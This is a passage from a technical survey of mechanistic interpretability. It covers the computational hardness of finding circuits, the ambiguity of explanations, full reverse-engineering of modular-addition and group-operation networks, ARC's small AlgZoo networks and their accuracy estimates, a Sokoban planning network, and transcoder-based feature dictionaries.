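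Earlier work asked similar questions about a model's inputs instead of its neurons. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers three queries: the fewest input values that must change to reverse a decision, the fewest that guarantee it, and the number of ways to fill in unknown values that lead to a yes. All three are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. For decision trees, the queries about changing a decision and counting outcomes take only polynomial time. But finding the fewest values that guarantee a decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often regard as a standard example of an interpretable system. A person can follow a tree from top to bottom without finding those values, so a hard query does not show that a system is hard to understand.

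A small change to the query can also make it much easier to answer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for a set of input features that is enough to determine a model's predictions on average over a fixed dataset. Knowing more features never makes this average worse, so they can discard features one at a time until every remaining one is needed, which takes polynomial time even for neural networks. For a single prediction, knowing an extra feature can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same, and finding such a set is NP-hard. In Adolfi and colleagues' work, by contrast, covering more inputs made the problem harder, because a circuit had to be right on all of them.

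### Can any algorithm reverse engineer every network?

Gurushankar and Grover (2021) argue in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* that someone who has reverse engineered a system should be able to say how to change it. Under their definition, the reverse engineer must produce a program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or reports that no such set exists within some limit. Each intervention changes what one node computes at one moment. Limiting the program's length can stop the engineer from storing every answer in it.

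They then prove that no algorithm can do this for every system, even if the program can be arbitrarily long. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given nontrivial property. If a universal reverse engineer existed, it could find the interventions needed to give a system such a property. It would return "no interventions" exactly when the system already had the property, so we could use it to decide whether any system has the property, which Rice's theorem rules out.

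This result depends on an assumption that real networks don't meet. Each node must be able to hold infinitely many different values, such as any fraction stored exactly. Gurushankar and Grover show that if the number of values is finite, the system is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Computers store activations in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so the proof doesn't apply to a network running on one. The number of states may still be far too large to search, but that is a practical limit. (A network with access to unlimited external memory would be a different case.)

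The theorem also allows particular systems to be easy. In one of Gurushankar and Grover's examples, a message travels along the diagonal of a grid of nodes, and the task is to send it to another node. To reach the node in row 700 and column 300, we need to change a path of 400 nodes from the diagonal. One short rule works for every destination and grid size.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

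NP-hardness has a similar limitation, since it means only that no fast method works on every network. The hard cases could be strange networks that training would never produce. NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Satisfiability programs work reasonably well on many real problems. The basic circuit query is NP-complete, so we can translate it into satisfiability and use those programs, though the translated problem may be enormous for a large network.

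Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that current methods often disagree with each other and often return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts. Unfaithful circuits are a sign that the search is difficult, but disagreement is weaker evidence, because two methods could both succeed and return different circuits if the network has more than one.

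The hardness results also mostly concern the smallest circuit, or one below a size limit. A complete explanation can use a larger circuit, as long as people or machines can use it. Researchers can also look for circuits with provable properties, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does despite the hardness results.

### One network, several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and criteria single it out. The translator network has no identifiable minimal circuit. Ana and Ben are enough to keep the output on, but so are Cara, Dev and Eve, and neither group is enough if it loses any member. If we remove translators one at a time, the order determines which group remains.

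Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes their work as the most systematic demonstration of it. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which turn true/false inputs into a true/false output. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for somewhere in the network that carries it out.

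Both strategies produced many valid explanations. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network when the researchers intervened on it. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. The search was exhaustive, so the ambiguity can't be the result of a poor search method.

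The network that computes h₁ − 2h₂ shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose that we treat an output above 0.5 as a yes. Here are three accounts of what it does with on/off inputs:

- It counts the inputs that are on, and subtracts 2 if both are on.
- It says yes if at least one input is on and it is not the case that both are.
- It says yes if exactly one of the statements "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on" is true.

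In each account, h₁ represents the count or "at least one", and h₂ represents "both". All three accounts give the right answer for all four inputs. But suppose we take h₁ from a run in which both inputs are off and h₂ from a run in which both are on. The output is 0 − 2 = −2, which means "no". The third account predicts "yes", because "both" is true and "at least one" is false. We can therefore reject it. Researchers call this test an interchange intervention.

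The other two accounts pass every test of this type if we check only whether the answer is yes or no, but we can tell them apart by the number. If h₁ comes from a run with both inputs on and h₂ from a run with both off, the output is 2. The counting account predicts the 2, while the other predicts only a yes. The two are compatible, but the counting account contains more information.

### When any algorithm fits any network

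In that example, each variable has its own unit. In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations that gives each variable its own set of coordinates. They then swap the values of those coordinates between runs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the algorithm as an abstraction of the network. Most researchers who use this method, called causal abstraction, allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

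*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs could be listed one by one, that no layer loses information about the input, that the activations in each layer could be set to produce any output, and that the steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the layers.

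If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value each variable in the algorithm would have for that input. After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the later layers output the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But with a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were still random, even on sentences not used to train the map. A network with random weights cannot do the task, so a perfect score doesn't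 show that a network uses the algorithm.

Linear maps gave a more sensible result on the 410-million-parameter model. They came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. But nobody knows whether networks store all their information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't. A test limited to linear maps may therefore miss part of the computation, though the test becomes meaningless if it allows any map.

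The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. People may not be able to learn the map from limited data, and a learned map may not work on new inputs, so the theorem is less damaging than it may seem. In another experiment, the maps failed to match an algorithm that starts by copying the first part of the input, scoring only about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. Researchers can run the same test on a random network as a control, or count the map's complexity as part of the explanation, as surprise accounting counts an explanation's own coincidences against it. A map that has to solve the task itself would then add a lot of complexity to the explanation.

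### Circuits that change with the data

Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether a method finds the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the search on random resamples of the same data. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits were less stable in larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing some examples with equivalent ones can also lead to a substantially different circuit.

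Some of this instability comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares a common method, EAP-IG, with a newer one, CEAP, on separate samples of 1,000 examples. CEAP's circuits varied less from sample to sample than EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits in a model, so searching with a mixture of templates can combine several circuits into one.

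*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits that look different also work differently. It uses five Pythia models and a copying task, in which a sequence of words begins to repeat and the model must supply the next word. Running ACDC separately for rare and common words, and repeating each search with new samples, produced 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences do not by themselves show that the models use a separate mechanism to copy rare words.

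Further tests gave no reliable evidence of this. Connections that ACDC had found only for one range of word frequencies also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the models processed both in the same way. The tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. They might still miss very small differences in accuracy, or differences within a single component.

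The researchers suggest that many connections are individually dispensable because others can do the same job, so ACDC keeps only some of them. A small change in the data can affect which ones it keeps, just as the order of removal does with the translators. They also found that a looser test hides this variation. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in a circuit, instead of only those the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

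### Does it matter if there are several?

If several incompatible accounts pass every test we have, passing those tests gives us little reason to believe any one of them. This would be a serious problem for the aim of a complete explanation, especially for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who assume that a network contains an ideal explanation for researchers to find. It would also be a practical problem, because two accounts may agree on all the inputs we have tried but disagree about an unusual one, and we wouldn't know which to trust.

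But different accounts are sometimes compatible. Ana and Ben can keep the translator network's output on, and so can Cara, Dev and Eve. A complete explanation would include both groups and the fact that each can replace the other. An account with only one group would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test. So when a search returns several circuits for one behaviour, each may be part of a larger explanation. The shared core of connections in the Pythia models suggests that different searches can at least all find the most important part.

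Stricter criteria can rule out alternative explanations. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi et al., 2024) recommends that researchers work at all three of Marr's levels (goal, algorithm and implementation) and use what they learn at each to narrow down the possible explanations at the others. In speech research, for example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood what those circuits did much better once they had a theory of the steps involved in processing speech. The paper also warns that neural parts rarely correspond one-to-one with the steps of an algorithm, so even this approach may not always lead to a single explanation.

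Having several explanations seems harmless if they make the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters to us. The two surviving accounts of the toy network meet this condition for anyone who only needs a yes-or-no answer. With a larger network, finding out whether two accounts ever disagree can itself be hard. Deciding whether any input makes two networks with on/off inputs give different answers is NP-complete.

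## Which networks have been explained in full?

Despite the hardness results, several groups have tried to explain a small trained network completely. Most chose a task with an exact mathematical definition, and the best-known attempts involve addition.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock it is two. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with a modulus of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 226,000 parameters.

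They found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It then combines the values for a and b into the values for a + b, following the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

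Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number leaves its angle unchanged.

A single value of k would barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network mainly uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the wrong one gets only about 1.4.

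Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for this account. A formula with only these five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. The account fits individual neurons less well. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the researchers left the other 79 unchanged.

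The 70% improvement also shows that the formula does not match the network exactly. Something the formula omits makes the network's answers slightly worse, as the omitted heads did in Gao and Gao's circuit, and a complete account would include it. The losses are so small that the omission makes no practical difference here.

The account also helped to explain grokking, a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on them then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the addition algorithm had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm.

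### What the first account left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm for modular addition. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the MLP was still a black box. The original account described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

Yip and colleagues answered this question for a closely related network, in which attention averages the points on the circle for a and b. The midpoint lies at an angle s, halfway between the two points. This is half the angle for a + b, so the MLP has to double s. Zhong and colleagues had earlier called this method the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. They had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input.

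Each neuron in the MLP has its own offset, φ. It computes max(0, cos(s + φ)), and its connection to the answer c has a weight close to a multiple of cos(t + 2φ), where t is the angle for c. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum is the integral

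∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

taken over the whole circle. It is largest when t equals 2s, which is the angle for a + b. This explains how neurons that can only add and cut off negative values manage to double an angle.

With this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error on all inputs without trying each pair. They required only that the bound be smaller than the quantity being approximated, but the earlier accounts gave no such bound without trying every input. They also explained how the network handles inputs where a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between them is then near the centre and carries almost no information, so the network uses additional frequencies, each twice one of the main ones.

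Researchers later questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks trained with a modulus of 59 and also examined one published network of each type. In both published networks, a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency formed the flat disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already found that first-layer neurons follow simpler waves than Nanda and colleagues assumed.

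If this is right, separately trained networks have more in common than they seemed to, and an explanation of one is more likely to apply to others. But it also raises doubts about how researchers test explanations, because the original account passed its tests without explaining the middle of the computation, which it may also have misdescribed. The account's frequencies and final scoring formula still hold.

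### Shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, and combining shuffles is another. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to such groups by replacing angles with matrices that multiply in the same way as the operations combine. Stander and colleagues then studied the same type of network on the same task and described a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group called cosets.

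In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had overlooked. The network has to combine two shuffles, x and y, and it scores each possible answer z. In an idealised version of the network, the score depends only on what remains of z after undoing x and y. When z is right, nothing remains and the score is highest. The same reasoning covers all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

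Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to turn this explanation into a guarantee. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for the difference to overturn, the real network must be right. The program ran three times faster than trying every pair and proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, either the explanation fits less well or the program's bounds are too loose.

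*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis of modular addition to all finite abelian groups (those in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter) by treating each as several modular additions side by side. These tasks are highly symmetric, and mathematicians had developed the tools for analyzing them long before anyone trained a network on them. Other tasks may have less symmetry and fewer existing tools.

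### Estimating accuracy from the weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of much smaller networks that it considers a serious challenge to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models rather than fully understanding slightly complex ones.

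A description of the task is not enough to explain a network, because the network may not do the task perfectly. In an extreme example, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* claims to explain the mechanism of a small transformer but argues that the transformer never learned the function it was trained on. An explanation that assumes a network does its task correctly would predict 100% accuracy, whatever the network's actual accuracy.

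ARC therefore asks for a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure without averaging over sampled runs. Guessing, without looking at the weights, that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time counts as a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one. ARC judges the quality of estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. The estimate matches sampling if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error of sampling after n runs is p(1 − p)/n. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an answer within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. A single estimate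 may be close by luck, so ARC wants a method to match sampling on average over many versions of a network. ARC conjectures that such a method always exists, given suitable advice about the network.

The other is surprise accounting. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise, so correctly calling ten coin tosses carries 10 bits. The surprise in an explanation comes from checks that could easily have turned out differently. ARC adds this to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once we have the explanation, and compares the total with the optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes about 10 bits of optimisation.

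ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation applied in training, because training can account for that much luck. An explanation that needs more coincidences than training could have produced has probably missed a reason why some of them occur together.

### Ten parameters

The networks ARC has studied most are recurrent, which means they read a list one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each number. A neuron's new value is a weighted sum of the neurons' old values and the new number, with negative results replaced by zero. At the end, the network scores each position in the list, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

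The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, one after the other. It has to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, x, its neurons hold max(0, x) and max(0, −x). After reading the second, y, they hold max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). The first neuron ends up above zero if y is larger, and the second does if x is larger. For example, if x is 3 and y is 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 0 and 2, so the network picks y.

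The trained network does nearly the same thing with imperfect weights. Suppose that x is positive and that we rescale the neurons, which does not change the network's answers. The final values are then

max(0, y − px) and max(0, rx − y),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If y is less than px, only the second neuron is active, and the network correctly treats y as smaller. If y is greater than rx, only the first is active, and the network is right again. Between px and rx, both neurons are active. The difference between the two scores then has the form ax − by, so the network is right for every such pair only if a and b are equal.

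When x is negative, there are three similar regions, which makes six altogether. In each of the two middle regions, a and b agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. To find the error rate, we can plot x and y as a point in the plane. The network makes mistakes only in two thin wedges between the line y = x and the line where ax = by. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. ARC draws the inputs from a standard bell curve, so all directions from the centre are equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about

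(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to produce more than a few mistakes. The surprise adds up as follows.

| Step | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
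| Work out the six regions | 0 |
| Check which of a and b is larger in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 |
| Check that a and b agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 middle regions | 22 |
| Remaining surprise about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The 4 bits for the outer regions seem unnecessary. Where y is less than px, for example, the difference between the scores is a multiple of rx − y, so comparing its coefficients only rechecks that r is at least 1. The other three outer regions work the same way, so the total should be nearer 36.

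This doesn't affect ARC's conclusion that it has a full understanding, but that conclusion also depends on how much optimisation training did, which ARC did not measure. ARC argues that about 40 bits of optimisation is plausible, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in the middle regions. That seems reasonable, but relying on an estimate makes the conclusion less exact than the table suggests.

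### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

ARC's explanation of the smallest network goes through its regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC doesn't think the same approach would count as understanding a much longer computation. The next network ARC studied has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has only 32 parameters but still too many regions for ARC to accept a purely case-by-case explanation.

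ARC reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries, meaning groups of regions that behave nearly the same way. Using more or fewer of these symmetries gave two estimates that required different amounts of computation, and ARC could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but it is less sure than for the smallest one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

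The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. Over ten steps, its hidden neurons have 2¹⁶⁰ possible on-off combinations, too many to check one by one, although most may never occur. ARC instead looked for features in the hidden neurons.

Five of the network's neurons form a nearly separate circuit. If we round their weights to the nearest whole number, we can calculate their activations by hand as the network processes the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4.

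| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if they were all negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that.

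Ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. After the network has read the 4, neuron 7 holds 5 − 4 = 1. Neuron 1 ignores the 5, so it holds 4 − 4 = 0. The difference between them shows that the 5 was the largest number and that the next largest is 1 lower.

ARC generalised this idea into a hand-built network that compares the maximum with and without each of the ten numbers. It needs 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. Its accuracy shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built version.

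Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so it is hard to separate them into circuits. Rounding the weights also introduces errors, which get worse for neurons that depend on several others. Estimating the network's accuracy requires tracking those errors, because they affect which lists the network gets wrong. ARC has not managed this, so it regards its explanation as incomplete. It would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and it thinks fully understanding the network would be even harder.

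### Attempts by readers

ARC invited others to try to explain the 432-parameter network, and at least two people tried in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One reader found that a simple formula predicted the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, and about 95% in some cases. The reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, since it covered only some of the neurons and did not show how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

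Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the network as a whole. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy, so he could not ignore many of them. He found that the hidden neurons' values follow a spiral after the network receives a large number. How far along the spiral they are when the list ends indicates where the number was in the list. A smaller shift in the values indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

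Another participant asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of only observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, each step is linear, so he could combine all the steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. For lists in which the largest number comes first, three dimensions capture 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores. He was not sure he had done exactly what ARC asked for.

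Keane also found that the network is right 100% of the time if every number except the largest two is set to zero. This makes it easier to see how the network works, but his analysis does not yet give a good estimate of the network's accuracy, because the mistakes must depend on the smaller numbers and his matrices describe what happens to the two largest. Estimating the accuracy from the two largest numbers alone would give 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. That is about as large as the typical error from sampling only 20 lists.

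No published solution for the 432-parameter network was known as of early October 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success on wide networks with random weights, but this network is not wide and its weights are not random.

### A network that plans

Researchers have gone further with some larger networks by accepting a less exact account. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The network's three recurrent layers alone contain more than 300,000 weights, and it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move.

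The network repeats the same computation at every square of the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, which are grids with one activation per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them store a plan. If the "down" channel is active where a box stands, for example, the plan is to push that box down from there. The network represents a path across the board as a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next.

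Certain weights extend the plan's paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, either straight ahead or around a corner, until they reach an obstacle. When a path looks bad, negative activation spreads along it and removes it. If several directions remain possible at one square, the strongest suppresses the others. A traditional search program also extends, scores and abandons paths, but it keeps one description of the whole board, while this network plans for each box separately.

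Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account by changing activations to make the network take a different action. This worked about 99% of the time for channels that represent the next action and 86% for channels that represent the movement of boxes. It worked only 53% of the time for channels that represent the player's movement, partly because those channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

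They also erased what the 59 channels that hold the plan had stored from earlier steps, which cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. So the other channels also matter, but much less than the plan channels.

The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Some of these seem to help on harder puzzles, perhaps by guiding the search. They also don't know why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away. They fairly describe their work as a partial reverse engineering. It explains what kind of algorithm the network uses, but nobody could use it to calculate how many puzzles the network will solve.

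### Is ARC's standard too strict?

The addition networks show why a strict numerical standard is useful. Researchers had a convincing explanation of these networks, supported by careful experiments, but had not explained how the MLP computed its output. Requiring them to derive a number from the weights would have revealed this gap, as it does for the 432-parameter network.

But sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate a small network's error rate. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs almost instantly. A watchmaker who understands a watch completely may still time it to find out how many seconds it loses each day, because deducing the answer from the gears would mean measuring tiny flaws that have little to do with how a watch works. Similarly, someone could understand how a network finds the second-largest number without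 being able to calculate its error rate efficiently.

Surprise accounting avoids the comparison with sampling but depends on the number of bits of optimisation, which is hard to measure. The number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit. If each weight takes 32 bits, the limit is 320 bits for the ten-parameter network and 13,824 for the 432-parameter one. An explanation's total surprise could be well below this limit and still exceed the actual number of bits of optimisation.

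In another respect, ARC's standard may be too lenient for someone who wants to understand a network. Accuracy is an average, and a method could estimate it well without showing which inputs the network gets wrong. The estimate might also come from a long calculation that no person could follow. ARC accepts this and says its approach may not count as interpretability.

The explanation of the 432-parameter network would be incomplete even by a looser standard, because the roles of most of the neurons are unclear and the network needs nearly all of them. The choice of standard matters more for modular addition. Together, the accounts of Nanda, Yip and their colleagues explain why the answers are right for every pair of numbers. Many people would reasonably call that complete, though it doesn't explain every small deviation from the ideal formula.

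### What failure at 432 parameters implies

Researchers understand the modular addition network much better than the 432-parameter network, even though it has about 500 times as many parameters. Difficulty explaining the smaller network therefore doesn't show that networks with billions of parameters can't be explained. Size seems to matter less than whether the same short rule covers most of what a network does.

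Small networks may even be harder to explain in some ways. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, while ARC's clearer design for the same task uses 22, so training may have had to combine several functions in the same neurons. A network with more neurons might keep those functions separate. But large language models may not have neurons to spare either, because they may rely on superposition.

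ARC points out that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so a complete explanation of such a model would have to include how it does them. But a language model might not do them the same way as a recurrent network. A recurrent network has to store what it needs from each number before it processes the next, whereas a transformer can still access the earlier numbers. The transformer's method could therefore be simpler, even if attempts to explain the recurrent network fail.

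The failure is also recent, and only a few people at ARC and a few readers have tried. Nobody has shown that a good mechanistic estimate is impossible. But ARC got its best results by reading weights and finding patterns by hand, and in this network that method revealed clear roles for only five neurons. Working by hand would be hopeless for a language model even if every circuit were as clear as those five neurons, so ARC now wants algorithms that produce the estimates automatically. The 432-parameter network is a convenient test for these algorithms because anyone can download it and find its true accuracy by sampling.

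## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Nobody has explained a large language model completely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse engineering a network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and says the gap may widen as models grow.

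It is harder to say how large the explained part is, because researchers measure different things. A percentage may refer to the activations an explanation reproduces, the outputs it predicts, or the prompts its authors feel they understand. Most available figures also come from the people who built the method being evaluated.

### Rewriting activations as features

ARC could read the weights of its small networks one by one. For a model with billions of weights, researchers usually train a second network to find the features. The best-known type is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Its encoder turns the activations into this list. Its decoder has a direction for each entry, multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results. Training brings the rebuilt activations as close as possible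 to the originals while penalising the use of many nonzero entries at once. If this works, each entry corresponds to one feature, which people can identify by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

In the earlier example of two neurons that represent three features, a simple autoencoder can exactly rebuild the activations when only one feature is active. When two are active at strength 1, the encoder gives each a value of only 0.5, so the decoder returns activations with the right direction but half the correct length. The reconstruction error is 25% by squared length, the usual measure.

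A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same structure and a different task. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ it computes

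aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ) and ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where xℓ is the residual stream, aℓ is the list of feature activations, ŷℓ is the predicted MLP output, and the E's and D's are matrices that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero.

Letting a transcoder's features write to many layers makes the explanation shorter. When a model completed an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But it also left out an interaction that the separate transcoders showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the model really uses that interaction, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

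Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024.

| Largest dictionary | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

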